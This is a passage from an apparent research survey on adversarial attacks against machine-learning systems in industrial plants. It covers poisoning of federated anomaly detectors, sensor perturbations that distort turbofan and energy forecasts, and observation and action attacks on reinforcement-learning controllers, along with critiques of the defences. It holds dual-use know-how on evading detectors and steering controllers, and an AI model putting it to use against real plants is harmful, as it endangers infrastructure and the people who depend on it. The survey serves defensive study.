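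The server never receives the data behind an update, so it can't check directly whether a site has included attack rows as normal ones. In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, three of ten simulated SWaT sites did this to make the shared autoencoder reproduce particular attacks. When the server simply averaged the updates, mean recall on the targeted attacks over 20 runs fell from 0.198 to 0.133. The overall F1 score barely changed, from 0.771 without the malicious sites to 0.773 with them, so an operator checking only that score would have missed the problem. However, the detector already missed about four fifths of the targeted attack rows without the malicious sites, so recall had little room to fall.

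Rules for detecting unusual updates gave uneven protection. Taking the median of the updates did not stop the poisoning. FLTrust, which compares each update with one computed on clean data held by the server, limited the loss to 2 percentage points or less in a smaller test.

### What a physical check on training data stops

*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* proposes checking a site's training data before accepting its update. The software learns two types of invariant from clean data: agreement between a pump's state and the flow, and mass balances for the tanks. It rejects a site's batch if more than 1% of the rows break any invariant by more than a set tolerance.

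The invariants determine how many recorded attacks the check can recognize. An attack counts as covered if more than 1% of its rows break an invariant.

| Plant and set | Invariants | Attacks covered | Share of attack rows in covered attacks | Honest rows in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, narrow | 5 | 12 of 35 | 10% | 0.21% |
| SWaT, wide | 9 | 20 of 35 | 82% | 0.36% |
| WADI | 7 | 3 of 14 | 20% | 0.14% |

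Most of the jump from 10% to 82% comes from one ten-hour attack, which accounts for about 7,200 of the 10,931 attack rows. Without it, the wide set would cover about half of the remaining rows. The researchers also loosened the criteria for accepting invariants after seeing the narrow set miss this attack, so 82% is an optimistic estimate of coverage on new attacks.

The wide set of invariants rejected all 60 batches of fabricated data, such as recordings with the pump states shifted by five minutes, and 57 of 60 batches containing replayed attacks. It rejected none of the ten honest sites. When a better-informed attacker adjusted the replayed readings to satisfy the invariants, 38 of the 60 batches passed, but the adjustment also weakened the poison. Across five combination rules, the adjustment alone reduced the loss of recall by 55%, and the adjustment and the check together reduced it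 by 78% (95% confidence interval 57% to 97%). These figures exclude runs in which the poison did almost no damage. In one adjusted batch, a flow meter read −62 cubic metres per hour, which a simple range limit might have caught.

The check still misses several kinds of poisoned data. It accepts genuine recordings spliced together in the wrong order, because only the rows at the joins look wrong. It also misses attacks that break no invariant. Coverage is low on WADI because the testbed doesn't meter how much water its consumers draw, so the software can't calculate a reliable tank balance. On HAI, a testbed with a boiler and a steam turbine, the check accepted every batch.

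The check also doesn't stop a site from training on honest data and then altering its update, so the server still needs a rule such as FLTrust. To keep plant data private, a site can supply a cryptographic proof that at least 31 of 32 rows chosen at random from 1,024 satisfy the invariants. Producing the proof took 12 seconds and 3.8 gigabytes of memory on an ordinary computer, far more memory than a typical sensor or microcontroller has. The proof doesn't show which data the site trained on, so a dishonest site could pass the check with one batch and train on another. The server could catch some of these cases by re-running the training on randomly selected batches, but the sites would have to reveal those batches.

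## False predictions in maintenance, fault diagnosis and energy forecasting

A false prediction from a forecasting model does harm only if it changes a decision, such as when to repair a machine or how much electricity to buy. Almost any change to the model's input shifts its output a little, but the attacker has to shift it enough to change that decision. With a detector, the attacker instead has to push the score below the detector's own threshold to prevent an alarm.

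### From sensor history to remaining useful life

Much of the research on maintenance forecasts uses C-MAPSS, a NASA dataset of simulated turbofan engines. Each row covers one cycle, or about an hour of flight, and contains readings from 21 sensors for quantities such as temperature and pressure. The training engines run until they fail, so their true remaining useful life is known at every cycle. For instance, an engine that fails at cycle 192 has a remaining useful life of 92 cycles at cycle 100.

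The model takes a window of recent rows, often 80 cycles, and outputs a single number. In the simplest part of the dataset, seven of the sensors never change, so the input consists of 80 × 14 = 1,120 readings. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the squared difference between predicted and true remaining life. Researchers usually report accuracy as the root mean square error (RMSE):

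RMSE = √( (1/N) · Σ (prediction − truth)² ).

Squaring removes the sign, so a prediction 20 cycles too high counts the same as one 20 cycles too low. Squaring also gives large errors extra weight. If eight of nine predictions are perfect and the ninth is off by 90 cycles, the RMSE is 30, the same as if all nine were off by 30.

### How an error changes the repair date

The direction of a prediction error matters to a maintenance crew because overestimating a machine's remaining life delays a repair, while underestimating it stops a healthy machine. Suppose a plant inspects a machine every 20 cycles and orders service when its predicted remaining life falls below 30 cycles. At today's inspection, the machine actually has 25 cycles left.

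| Error in the prediction | Predicted today (25 left) | Predicted at the next inspection (5 left) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | – | Service today |
| +10 | 35 | 15 | Service one inspection late |
| +30, lasting | 55 | 35 | Failure before the third inspection |

With an error of +10, the crew still reaches the machine with five cycles to spare, though that may be too late if a spare part takes a week to arrive. With an error of −20, the crew services the machine at the previous inspection, when it has 45 cycles left, and wastes 20 cycles of useful life.

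The last inspection before a failure comes with at most 20 cycles left, so a lasting error of less than +10 can't make the crew miss the repair entirely, while an error of +30 always does. Between these values, if failures are spread evenly between inspections, an error of e cycles lets a share (e − 10)/20 of machines fail. The safe margin of 10 is the service threshold minus the inspection interval. Inspecting every 10 cycles would raise the margin to 20 without changing the model.

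### Two studies of turbofan engines

In a 2019 study, Mode and colleagues falsified three of the 21 sensors, two for temperature and one for pressure, from cycle 130 onward. They added either a constant 0.02% to each reading or a random amount between 0.01% and 0.05%, without computing gradients. One version of the attack lasted 20 cycles and the other continued to the end of the data. They attacked a convolutional network (CNN) and two types of recurrent network (LSTM and GRU), tested on 37 engines. The table gives the RMSE for the most and least affected models.

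| Model | No attack | Constant, 20 cycles | Random, 20 cycles | Constant, to the end | Random, to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 7.50 | 31.46 | 46.91 | 85.07 | 139.15 |
| GRU | 5.36 | 17.64 | 19.30 | 35.38 | 43.80 |

The random noise probably did more damage than the constant offset because it acted as a larger offset with some random variation. The noise appears to be always positive, and if it is spread evenly over its range, it averages 0.03%, 1.5 times the constant offset. Random errors in both directions would mostly cancel in a model with many inputs.

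The percentages also make the changes sound smaller than they are, because they are measured against the whole reading rather than the range over which it varies. If a temperature stays between 640 and 645 degrees for an engine's life, a change of 0.05% is 0.32 degrees, or 6% of that range.

The 20-cycle attack distorted predictions for more than 45 cycles. A model that reads 80 cycles at once keeps each false row in its window for 80 predictions, so 20 false rows affect 99 predictions in a row. Mode and colleagues compared GRU models with windows of 60, 70, 80 and 90 cycles. The 80-cycle model was the most accurate on clean data and the 70-cycle model was the least affected by the attacks, so the shortest window was best on neither measure.

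A smaller prediction error can be more dangerous than a larger one because it is harder to notice. On one engine, the continuous attack made the LSTM and GRU predictions jump to about 200 cycles while the true remaining life fell below 100. A maintenance engineer might conclude that the engine was healthy. The CNN's prediction rose above its value at the start of the engine's recording, and Mode and colleagues expect that an operator would probably notice this and suspect a fault.

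Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)*, attacked the same three types of network with two gradient-based methods, FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is essentially PGD without the random starting points. BIM took 100 steps, and the limit ε was 0.3 on scaled readings. The table includes transfer attacks, which they computed on one network and tried on another. The RMSE values for attacks that used the target network's own gradients were calculated from the percentage increases they report.

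| Network attacked | No attack | Gradients from | After FGSM | After BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 7.9 | CNN | 26.2 | 39.1 |
| CNN | 7.9 | LSTM | 18.2 | 31.1 |
| CNN | 7.9 | GRU | 16.2 | 30.5 |
| LSTM | 5.8 | LSTM | 19.5 | 32.1 |
| LSTM | 5.8 | CNN | 17.8 | 28.5 |
| LSTM | 5.8 | GRU | 10.9 | 19.5 |
| GRU | 5.8 | GRU | 17.0 | 31.5 |
| GRU | 5.8 | CNN | 12.2 | 24.1 |
| GRU | 5.8 | LSTM | 11.3 | 18.7 |

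BIM transferred well between networks, doing at least as much damage with another network's gradients as FGSM did with those of the network under attack. By contrast, Ghosh and colleagues found that PGD transferred worse than FGSM against plant detectors. All three networks in the BIM test were trained on data from the same engines, though, and a real attacker might not have that data.

The size of the perturbations is hard to judge. On a scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.3 would be 30% of a sensor's range, but Mode and Hoque also tried an ε of 1.2, which suggests a wider scale. They call the attack stealthy because the false readings often stay within each sensor's limits. They did not test the readings with an anomaly detector or check whether the false temperatures and pressures were physically consistent.

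Nor did the attacker choose the direction of the error. The gradient of the squared error is

∇ₓ(f(x) − y)² = 2 · (f(x) − y) · ∇ₓf(x).

An untargeted attack pushes the prediction f(x) further in the direction of its existing error, because the first factor is positive when f(x) is too high and negative when it is too low. For one engine, the CNN's prediction fell from 132 to 97 under FGSM and to 78 under BIM. An attacker who wanted to delay a repair would drop the first factor and follow ∇ₓf(x), which always points toward a longer predicted life.

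Both turbofan studies measure prediction error but don't simulate a repair schedule, so they don't show how the attacks would affect maintenance. Under the rules of the maintenance example, a fall in the prediction from 132 to 78 changes nothing, because both numbers are far above 30. The GRU's RMSE of 24.1 under the attack transferred from the CNN doesn't show whether its predictions were too high or too low. If every prediction were 24 cycles too high, about 70% of the machines in the example would fail before service, whereas if every prediction were 24 cycles too low, none would fail but each service would waste an average of 24 cycles of useful life.

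### DODEM: two models and a switch

Adversarial training usually lowers a model's accuracy on clean data. To avoid this, *DODEM* (Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli, 2023) keeps two versions of the model and uses a detector to choose between them. The version trained on clean data makes the prediction if the readings look normal, and an adversarially retrained version makes it if they look false.

The detector computes 37 features from a sliding window of readings. Eight are statistics such as the mean and range, four measure how irregular the signal is, and an autoencoder learns the other 25. The detector then uses the local outlier factor, the density-based method from the section on poisoning, to compare these features with clean training data. Gungor and colleagues scored the detector with F2, a version of F1 that gives recall more weight than precision. The average was 0.89, with scores of up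 to 1 on the simplest C-MAPSS subset and about 0.80 on the most complex.

Gungor and colleagues retrained the second version with adversarial examples computed on a CNN that had learned from a different subset of C-MAPSS. They chose this approach after a surprising transfer test. Attacks on models for one subset raised the average RMSE to 46.7 when the surrogate had learned from that same subset, but to 79.9 when it had learned from a simpler one. If this holds for real machines, keeping a plant's data secret protects less against surrogate attacks than one would expect.

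Gungor and colleagues tested DODEM with FGSM, BIM and a momentum-based variant of BIM, altering 1% to 20% of the test samples. DODEM's average RMSE was 21% to 49% lower than the standard model's and 15% to 37% lower than that of the retrained model alone, depending on the subset and the attack.

The tests favour the defence in two ways. First, the attacks target only the predictor, although an attacker who knew about DODEM would also try to get past its detector. Second, the false samples appear at random moments, so the signal jumps between true and false values. A steady offset like the one in the 2019 study would produce only one jump, at the start, and might be harder to detect. Gungor and colleagues also report the detector's best score over several settings, but a plant without recorded attacks could not identify the best setting.

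### Fault diagnosis

A forecasting model estimates when a machine will fail, while a fault-diagnosis model classifies the machine's condition as normal or as one of the known faults. An attacker may want to hide a fault, fake one or make one fault look like another.

Passing off one fault as another may be the easiest of the three. Suppose a pump has a leak, and a diagnosis model with 50 sensor inputs chooses the label with the highest score from "leak" at 2.0, "stuck valve" at 1.6 and "normal" at 0.5. Assume the weights for any two labels differ by 0.1 per sensor on average. By the formula from the fifty-sensor example, changing every reading by up to ε can then shift the gap between two scores by 50 × 0.1 × ε = 5ε. The attacker therefore needs an ε of 0.08 to close the 0.4 gap between "leak" and "stuck valve", but 0.30 to close the 1.5 gap between "leak" and "normal".

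The smaller change sends a technician to replace a working valve while the pump keeps leaking, and the larger one means that no technician is sent. Each is a single error in an accuracy score. To estimate the damage, a tester would need to report which labels the attack changed, what it changed them to, and what each mistake costs in downtime and parts.

### Attacking an energy forecast at chosen moments

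Utilities use forecasts of electricity demand to decide how much power to schedule or buy. (The section on system failure covers what happens on the grid when they schedule or buy the wrong amount.) As in the live WADI test, the attacker has to choose each false value before the next reading arrives.

*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on a CNN that predicts household electricity use one minute ahead. The attacker has white-box access to the CNN but can store only recent data. A second model estimates a range that should contain the true value. The attacker perturbs the input only when this range is unusually wide compared with recent ones, which happens in fewer than 10% of time steps.

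The main result from Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues is that choosing when to attack makes the forecast error up to 2.42 times higher than attacking without choosing the timing. They count the error only at the attacked steps. The table shows the RMSE under FGSM, averaged over 25 homes in the Austin area.

| ε | Chosen moments | No selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.230 | 0.098 |
| 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.130 |
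| 0.15 | 0.257 | 0.161 |

Tripling the perturbation barely raises the error at the chosen moments. Extrapolating both columns linearly to ε = 0 gives an error without an attack of about 0.22 at the chosen moments and 0.07 elsewhere. This rough estimate suggests that the forecaster's error was already about three times as large at the chosen moments, and that the perturbation added less error there than elsewhere.

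Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe the attack as striking when the model is most confident, but its selection rule picks times when the forecast range is wide, which means that the model is unsure. They also note that ranges widen when demand is volatile. Many of the attacks fell in periods of peak demand, which are hard to predict even without an attack. An attack at the peak may still do the most harm, because that is when a utility has the least spare capacity. Showing this would require comparing attacked and clean forecasts for the same minutes.

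Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues also report that selective attacks make a detector of adversarial inputs less reliable. In one test, the detector's F1 score fell from 0.369 to 0.165. They write that it still caught a large share of the attacks but also flagged many clean inputs.

### A forecaster that resists one attack and fails under another

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, tested a state-space forecasting model called SpaceTime. A state-space model condenses the past into a short list of numbers, called the state, which it updates at every time step. The attacker can make large changes as long as a detector raises no alarm.

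They used two attacks. One is a version of PGD that stops just before it would trigger the detector. The other needs neither gradients nor the model. SpaceTime is nearly linear for small changes, so if all past readings rise by 10%, the forecast rises by about 10% too. Suppose the detector raises an alarm when the length of the forecast error (its L2 norm) exceeds δ. If the forecaster is otherwise accurate, the attacker can multiply the input by up to

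1 ± δ/‖y‖,

where ‖y‖ is the length of the list of true future values. With δ = 400 and ‖y‖ = 2,000, the attacker can shift the whole forecast by almost 20% up or down without an alarm. The attacker needs to know the threshold and the true future values. For electricity demand, yesterday's values might be a good enough guess.

The table gives the mean absolute error on three public datasets, before any defensive training. Each dataset has its own units, so errors can be compared only within a row.

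| Data | No attack | PGD | Scaling attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.012 | 0.069 | 0.261 |
| River flow | 10.6 | 8.9 | 12.4 |
| US births | 379.1 | 379.5 | 922.4 |

PGD made the traffic forecast almost six times worse but had practically no effect on the births forecast. The much simpler scaling attack more than doubled the births error under the same detector, so testing with PGD alone could wrongly suggest that the births model was robust. PGD probably stopped far short of what the detector would have allowed, perhaps because its steps were too small. Oddly, PGD appears to improve the river-flow forecast. Anand and Pappas may have measured the clean and attacked errors on different samples.

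Adversarial training helped little. On the traffic data, with a different detector, it reduced the error under PGD from 0.069 to 0.065. For one large electricity customer, the retrained model had an error of about 46 on clean data. Under attack, the error was 225 with an autoencoder as the detector and 108 with a detector that measures the forecast error directly. Anand and Pappas favour the autoencoder because it allowed less forecast error per unit of perturbation. But it also let through much larger perturbations, so the total error, which a grid operator has to deal with, was higher.

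The mathematical analysis is a more useful guide for designers. With the nonlinear parts removed, the forecast is a matrix H times the input, and the worst perturbation of length 1 shifts the forecast by the largest singular value of H. That value can grow very large if the model is unstable. If the model multiplies its state by 1.05 every hour, a false reading from 84 hours ago has about 60 times its original effect, while a factor of 0.95 leaves about 1% of the effect. A developer can check these factors after training without running an attack. In a small experiment on a noisy sine wave, models with factors near or above 1 became more vulnerable as the input window or the forecast period grew longer, consistent with the analysis.

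### Steering a forecast toward a chosen value

An attacker who trades electricity, or who wants a utility to buy too little, needs a forecast error in a particular direction. In *Fre-CW*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) adapted Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack to produce such errors. The attack searches for a small perturbation that brings the forecast close to a target series, which was set 10% above the true future values. It compares the forecast and the target value by value and by frequency, so that the false input keeps its daily rhythm.

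When PatchTST, a transformer, forecast hourly electricity data, the attack reduced the average distance between its forecast and the attacker's target from 0.247 to 0.154 on scaled values. PGD reduced it only to 0.185. A simple linear forecaster was about equally easy to steer, with a distance of 0.151 after the attack.

These numbers show that an attacker can pull a forecast toward a chosen series, but not that the forecast became worse. The target is only 10% above the true values. If a typical scaled value is about 0.8, that is a difference of 0.08, much less than the 0.247 between the clean forecast and the target. Part of the attack's apparent success may therefore come from correcting the model's ordinary errors. An attacked forecast 0.154 from the target is at most about 0.23 from the truth, which may be no worse than the forecast without an attack. Real attackers also don't know the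 true future values needed to build this target. A better test would set a target far from the truth, such as a false evening peak, and build it from past data alone.

### Foundation models and signal repair

A time-series foundation model learns from a large collection of data and can then forecast a new series with few or no examples from it. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on such models in electricity forecasting. The attacker controls some of the smart meters and can query the forecaster but not see inside it. One attack method, DGA, searches for damaging inputs through repeated queries. The other, GenIAS, a method designed to generate anomalies, produces realistic-looking false sequences.

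The defence runs at a local control centre and leaves the forecaster unchanged. Because the detector must check a forecast before the actual values are known, it uses the forecaster to predict the later part of the recorded history from the earlier part, then compares the result with the meters' reported readings. Six small models each examine a different group of features, and a coordinating model combines their results. Shi and colleagues trained all seven together by reinforcement learning.

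The best version had an F1 score of at least 0.92 on all three electricity datasets under both attacks, while the anomaly detector built into TimeGPT, a commercial forecaster, never exceeded 0.32. Reinforcement learning contributed little to this result. In a separate comparison, the version that used it for coordination scored 0.965, and one that used an ordinary neural network instead scored 0.951.

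When the detector rejects an input, a repair program separates the signal into a slow trend and four levels of finer detail. It then shrinks the details, which are assumed to contain the perturbation, by an amount based on a similar stretch of clean data from the same customer. The table shows the relative squared error between the forecasts and those made with clean data, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is as bad as replacing the forecast with a flat line at its average.

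| Dataset | Attack | TimesFM, attacked | TimesFM, repaired | TimeLLM, attacked | TimeLLM, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NI | DGA | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| NI | GenIAS | 1.28 | 0.996 | 10.4 | 1.14 |
| HECP | DGA | 0.52 | 0.47 | 1.19 | 0.72 |
| HECP | GenIAS | 1.11 | 0.96 | 5.42 | 0.63 |
| Electricity | DGA | 3,627 | 2,004 | 25.4 | 9.4 |
| Electricity | GenIAS | 452,258 | 408,390 | 196 | 118 |

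Shi and colleagues emphasize the percentage reductions, which reach 89% for TimeLLM. That reduction is from 10.4 to 1.14, so the repaired forecast is one of five, out of twelve, that are still worse than a flat line. The very large values for the third dataset may come from stretches of nearly constant demand, where the measure divides by a number close to zero. Repair helped TimesFM much less than TimeLLM in relative terms.

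The attacks also made large changes to the data. On the NI data, the inputs altered by DGA had a relative squared error of 2.4, so the typical perturbation was about one and a half times as large as the signal's own variation. For GenIAS, it was more than three times as large. A detector should find changes of that size, so the high F1 scores are little evidence of how well it would handle small ones. Neither attack is designed to evade the detector, even though Shi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how the defence works.

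Detection and repair together took 8 milliseconds on average and 14.5 at worst. The IEEE 1646 standard sets a limit of 16 milliseconds, which also has to cover sending the message, so the slowest case leaves only 1.5 milliseconds for that.

Like the other three energy studies, this one measures forecasts and not the purchases or schedules that depend on them, but it also counts how often a repair makes the forecast worse. When the program repaired only inputs with a close match in the clean data, 2.1% of the repaired inputs gave a forecast more than 1% worse than before, compared with 5.4% when it repaired everything. During rare events, however, it found a close enough match for only 55% of the rejected inputs, and 9.7% of its repairs made the forecast worse. For the remaining inputs, the system falls back on a persistence forecast, which assumes that recent demand will continue, a poor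 assumption during a heatwave or a sudden cold spell.

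## Wrong actions from learned controllers

A learned controller's wrong output goes directly to a valve, a pump or a battery, whereas a wrong forecast harms a plant only if somebody acts on it. The plant's response changes the controller's next reading, and the controller may then correct its mistake or make it worse. Researchers can't tell which from recorded data, so they mostly test attacks on controllers in simulators.

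### A thermometer that reads a tenth of a degree too high

Take a system that heats or cools a room to keep it at a set temperature. At step t the room is x(t) degrees above its target, and the thermometer adds an error d. The controller cools in proportion to the reading, with a gain k, and b is the temperature change that one unit of cooling produces. The factor a describes how a deviation develops without any control. The next deviation is

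x(t+1) = a·x(t) − bk·(x(t) + d).

Let a = 1, so that an uncorrected deviation stays the same, and let bk = 0.5. If the room starts exactly on target and the thermometer reads 0.1 degrees too high, the controller starts to cool the room. The deviation goes to −0.05, then −0.075, −0.0875, and settles at −0.1, where the thermometer shows the target temperature and the controller stops cooling. The room stays 0.1 degrees too cold for as long as the error lasts.

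An attacker could also vary the error from step to step within the same limit of 0.1. Each step halves the existing deviation and adds at most 0.05, so a deviation of 0.1 cannot grow, and a larger one shrinks toward 0.1. No sequence of errors within the limit can therefore keep the room more than 0.1 degrees off target in the long run.

The same reasoning works for any loop of this form in which a − bk lies between −1 and 1, which is the condition for stability. If the reading error never exceeds D and bk is positive, the long-run deviation never exceeds

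bk·D / (1 − |a − bk|).

A bounded error in a stable linear loop thus causes a bounded deviation, but the bound depends on the tuning. With bk = 1.5, the controller overcorrects, and the formula gives a bound of 0.3 degrees instead of 0.1. A constant error still shifts the room by only 0.1 degrees, but an attacker who reverses the sign of the error at every step makes the temperature swing by 0.3 degrees either way.

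### Where the bound breaks down

Real actuators can apply only a limited correction. In a process where deviations grow by 20% per step without control, such as a reactor that gives off more heat as it warms, a = 1.2. With bk = 0.7 the loop is stable, and a constant reading error of 0.3 shifts the process by 0.42. If the actuator can correct at most 0.1 per step, it can't reduce a deviation above 0.5, which grows by more than 0.1 per step. A reading error of 0.3 still gives a shift of 0.42. An error of 0.4 would give a shift of 0.56 without the actuator limit, but with it the deviation passes 0.5 after five steps and then grows without bound, even if the attacker stops.

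A learned controller can also be more sensitive to errors at some readings than at others. In the linear loop, an error of 0.1 changes the next temperature by 0.05 degrees whatever the reading is. If a neural network's response is ten times steeper around some readings, the same error changes the temperature by half a degree there, and a white-box attacker can search for those readings. If the network has many inputs, the attacker can also spread the error over all of them, as in the fifty-sensor detector.

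Some controllers choose among fixed settings, such as on and off. Near the boundary between two settings, a tiny error in a reading can change the action completely, while farther away even a large error may have no effect. Fixed settings can therefore help either the attacker or the defender. Formal verification is needed to show that a controller keeps a plant within its limits for every permitted error (see the section on robustness claims).

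### Attacks on readings and attacks on actions

Researchers call a controller trained by reinforcement learning an agent. An agent controlling a building might receive less reward as energy use and discomfort rise. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal as finding a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total reward over time. Many agents also learn to estimate each action's value, the total reward that will follow it.

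In an observation attack, the attacker alters what the agent reads. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) writes this as

action = π(o + δ),

where o is the true observation, δ the perturbation and π the policy. The physical state then changes according to the action, not according to the false reading. In an action attack, the agent reads the truth and chooses an action a, but the actuator receives a + δ.

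In the room example, attacks on the reading and attacks on the action are interchangeable, because an error of 0.1 in the reading has the same effect as an error of 0.05 in the cooling. With a learned controller they differ, because a small false reading can trigger a large wrong action, whereas an action attack causes an error only as large as the attacker's change to the command. After an action attack, the agent also gets true readings of the damage and can try to repair it.

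### Making a battery charge at the wrong time

In *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah attacked agents that charge and discharge a building's battery in CityLearn, a simulator that uses recorded weather and electricity demand. Each agent reads 31 values every hour, including temperature, solar generation, prices and the battery's charge. The main measure is the ratio of the building's electricity consumption to its consumption with no controller. Without an attack, one agent reduced this ratio to 0.88.

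An ordinary untargeted attack changed about 99% of that agent's actions but raised consumption only to between 0.91 and 0.93. Most of the new actions were close to the old ones, and charging a battery slightly faster than planned has little effect on consumption. Broda-Milian and colleagues then trained a second agent to pick the worst action each hour and forced the first agent to take it. Consumption rose to 3.27, but the attack had to change the temperature readings by several degrees at a time, which anyone looking at the data would notice.

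The bifurcation attack lies between these two. The attacker divides the actions into charging and discharging and searches for a perturbation that moves the agent from its current group to any action in the other. For an agent with a single continuous output y, the attacker adds an artificial second output, −y, so that a method built for classifiers can treat charging and discharging as two classes.

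The table shows results for PGD with a limit ε of 0.05 on values scaled from 0 to 1. The discrete agent chooses among 20 charging levels, and the continuous agent can choose any level.

| | Continuous, direct attack | Continuous, bifurcation | Discrete, direct attack | Discrete, bifurcation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity consumption | 1.02 | 1.24 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Daily peak | 1.11 | 1.93 | 0.92 | 1.14 |
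| Hours with the direction reversed | 27% | 96% | 4% | 26% |

The discrete agent was much harder to attack, and Broda-Milian and colleagues found no significant difference between the two agents in normal operation. To check whether the action type or the training algorithm was responsible, they trained a continuous agent with the discrete agent's algorithm, and it was vulnerable too. Choosing from a fixed list of actions seems to protect the agent in this task with little loss of performance, though it may not suit machines that need fine control.

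To stay hidden, the attackers then reduced ε to 0.03, left the solar and time readings alone and kept every value within its normal range. Consumption with the continuous agent rose by 0.085, or nearly 10%. If consumption started near 0.88, it ended near 0.97, so the attack cancelled about 70% of the savings, but the building still used no more energy than it would have without a controller. The daily peak rose by 0.27, which could strain the grid if demand was already high elsewhere. Broda-Milian and colleagues, however, consider total consumption more important for grid stability.

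A statistical test found no significant difference between the false and true values over a whole simulated year, but it clearly separated the two sets when applied to the changes from one hour to the next. The test used the true data for comparison, which a real defender would not have. Broda-Milian and colleagues did not try to detect an attack from a few hours of data or by checking a simple energy balance. A building's net consumption should equal its load plus battery charging minus solar generation, so a perturbation that changes only the load reading might stand out.

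In a black-box version, the attacker needs only a record of the agent's observations and actions to train a surrogate, then computes a single-step attack on the surrogate. This attack cancelled the agent's savings at an ε of about 0.06 or less for the continuous agents and 0.13 for the discrete one. All of these values exceed 0.03, above which Broda-Milian and colleagues considered attacks statistically detectable. Random noise had no significant effect even at 0.2.

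As a defence, they alternated between training an attacker and training the discrete agent to withstand it. The resulting agent lost less performance under every attack but used more electricity in normal operation. Under the untargeted attack it still consumed more than the ordinary agent, so they don't generally recommend the method against white-box attackers. It helped more against the black-box attack. The attacker in training could move the electricity price by 52% of its range and the battery's charge by 32%, far more than the stealthy attack did. An agent that can't rely on prices may have little to optimize. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a common difficulty, because attacks that are too strong can make a task impossible to learn, while attacks that are too weak produce no real robustness.

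### False voltages in a distribution network

*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) reports a much better result for adversarial training. Its agent controls a simulated network with 123 buses (connection points). Once an hour, the agent sets transformers, capacitors, batteries and solar inverters to keep every voltage within 5% of nominal. The attacker can change each voltage reading by up to 10% of nominal. The violations are totals over 50 simulated days.

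| Agent's training | Reward, no attack | Violations under FGSM | Violations under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −7.11 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| With FGSM attacks | −6.88 | 0 | 257 |
| With PGD attacks | −6.73 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary agent had 650 violations even without an attack. PGD caused more violations than FGSM, although fewer than half of its changes reached the permitted maximum, compared with 92% of FGSM's. Training against PGD protected the agent from both attacks, while training against FGSM left it vulnerable to PGD, the stronger attack.

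The agent trained with PGD had no violations, which is surprising because a controller that relied only on voltage readings that can be wrong by 0.1 could leave a voltage 0.1 off target, twice the permitted deviation. The agent must therefore use other information too. It also reads the batteries' charge and its own previous settings, which the attacker can't change, and the simulated days all come from 15 load patterns, varied by up to 20%. It may have learned a daily routine that works whatever the voltage readings are. If so, it could fail on a day unlike those in the simulator. Chung and Zhang did not test this, or attacks larger than the ones used in training.

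The better reward without an attack is also unusual, since adversarial training normally reduces accuracy. Chung and Zhang think the attacks pushed the agent to explore more. The ordinary agent learned more slowly, so part of the advantage may come from comparing a well-trained agent with a poorly trained one.

A change of 0.1 is large for a voltage. It makes a normal reading look like a serious fault, which operators and ordinary alarms would probably notice. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) also allows changes of up to 10%, citing earlier work which found that a grid's usual data checks miss changes of that size. The earlier work concerned a different control task, and voltages vary much less than loads or power flows.

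Tjhay and colleagues propose testing agents that relieve overloaded power lines by measuring lost reward, how often a false reading changes the agent's decision, how long the grid keeps running, and how much reward the agent earns per action. The last measure can reveal an agent that keeps the grid running by making many unnecessary and costly changes. In the arrangement they describe, the agent only recommends actions and a human dispatcher accepts or rejects them, but a dispatcher who sees the same false readings may agree with the wrong advice.

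Attackers can also reach grid control indirectly, through the software that reports faults. *A Practical Adversarial Attack on Contingency Detection of Smart Energy Systems* (Sabounchi and Wei-Kocsis, 2021) describes an attack on a neural network that detects failures on a simulated nine-bus grid. The attacker sees only the detector's inputs and outputs. Computing gradients for each reading would be too slow for grid control, so the attack adds a wave-like noise pattern that takes little computation. A learned agent adjusts the pattern's width, frequency and direction to confuse the detector.

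The adversarial noise hid a physical attack on a generator from a detector while changing voltages by at most 0.01, a tenth of the limit in Chung and Zhang's test. The evidence is one simulated event, shown in graphs without an accuracy figure. The method used to create the noise penalizes large changes but does not enforce the equations that link voltages and power flows, so a separate check of those equations might detect the noise. Because the target was a detector, the experiment doesn't show what a controller or an operator would have done without the warning.

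### Altered commands and missing ones

An attacker who can change commands on their way to an actuator could often do damage without studying the agent. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) considers an attacker with a limited budget for changing actions, perhaps because moving an actuator takes energy or large changes would attract attention. The attacker knows the agent's parameters and uses them to choose harmful actions, since an action to which the agent assigns a low value or a low probability is likely to be a bad one.

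The simpler of their two attacks computes the most harmful change of a fixed size at each step. The other runs a copy of the agent and its environment several steps ahead and divides the same total perturbation budget among those steps, using more where it does more harm. It recalculates the plan after each real step. With equal budgets, looking ahead did significantly more damage. The danger in a closed loop therefore depends on the timing of the changes as well as their size. But looking ahead requires an accurate simulator of the plant, as did the poisoning attacks on the simulated chemical process.

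*Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training* (Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) used the step-by-step attack to train more robust agents and tested them in Lunar Lander, a simple game in which the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. The attack was limited by either its L2 norm or its L1 norm, the sum of the sizes of all changes.

| Agent's training | Limit on the attack | Reward, no attack | Reward under attack |
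|---|---|---|---|
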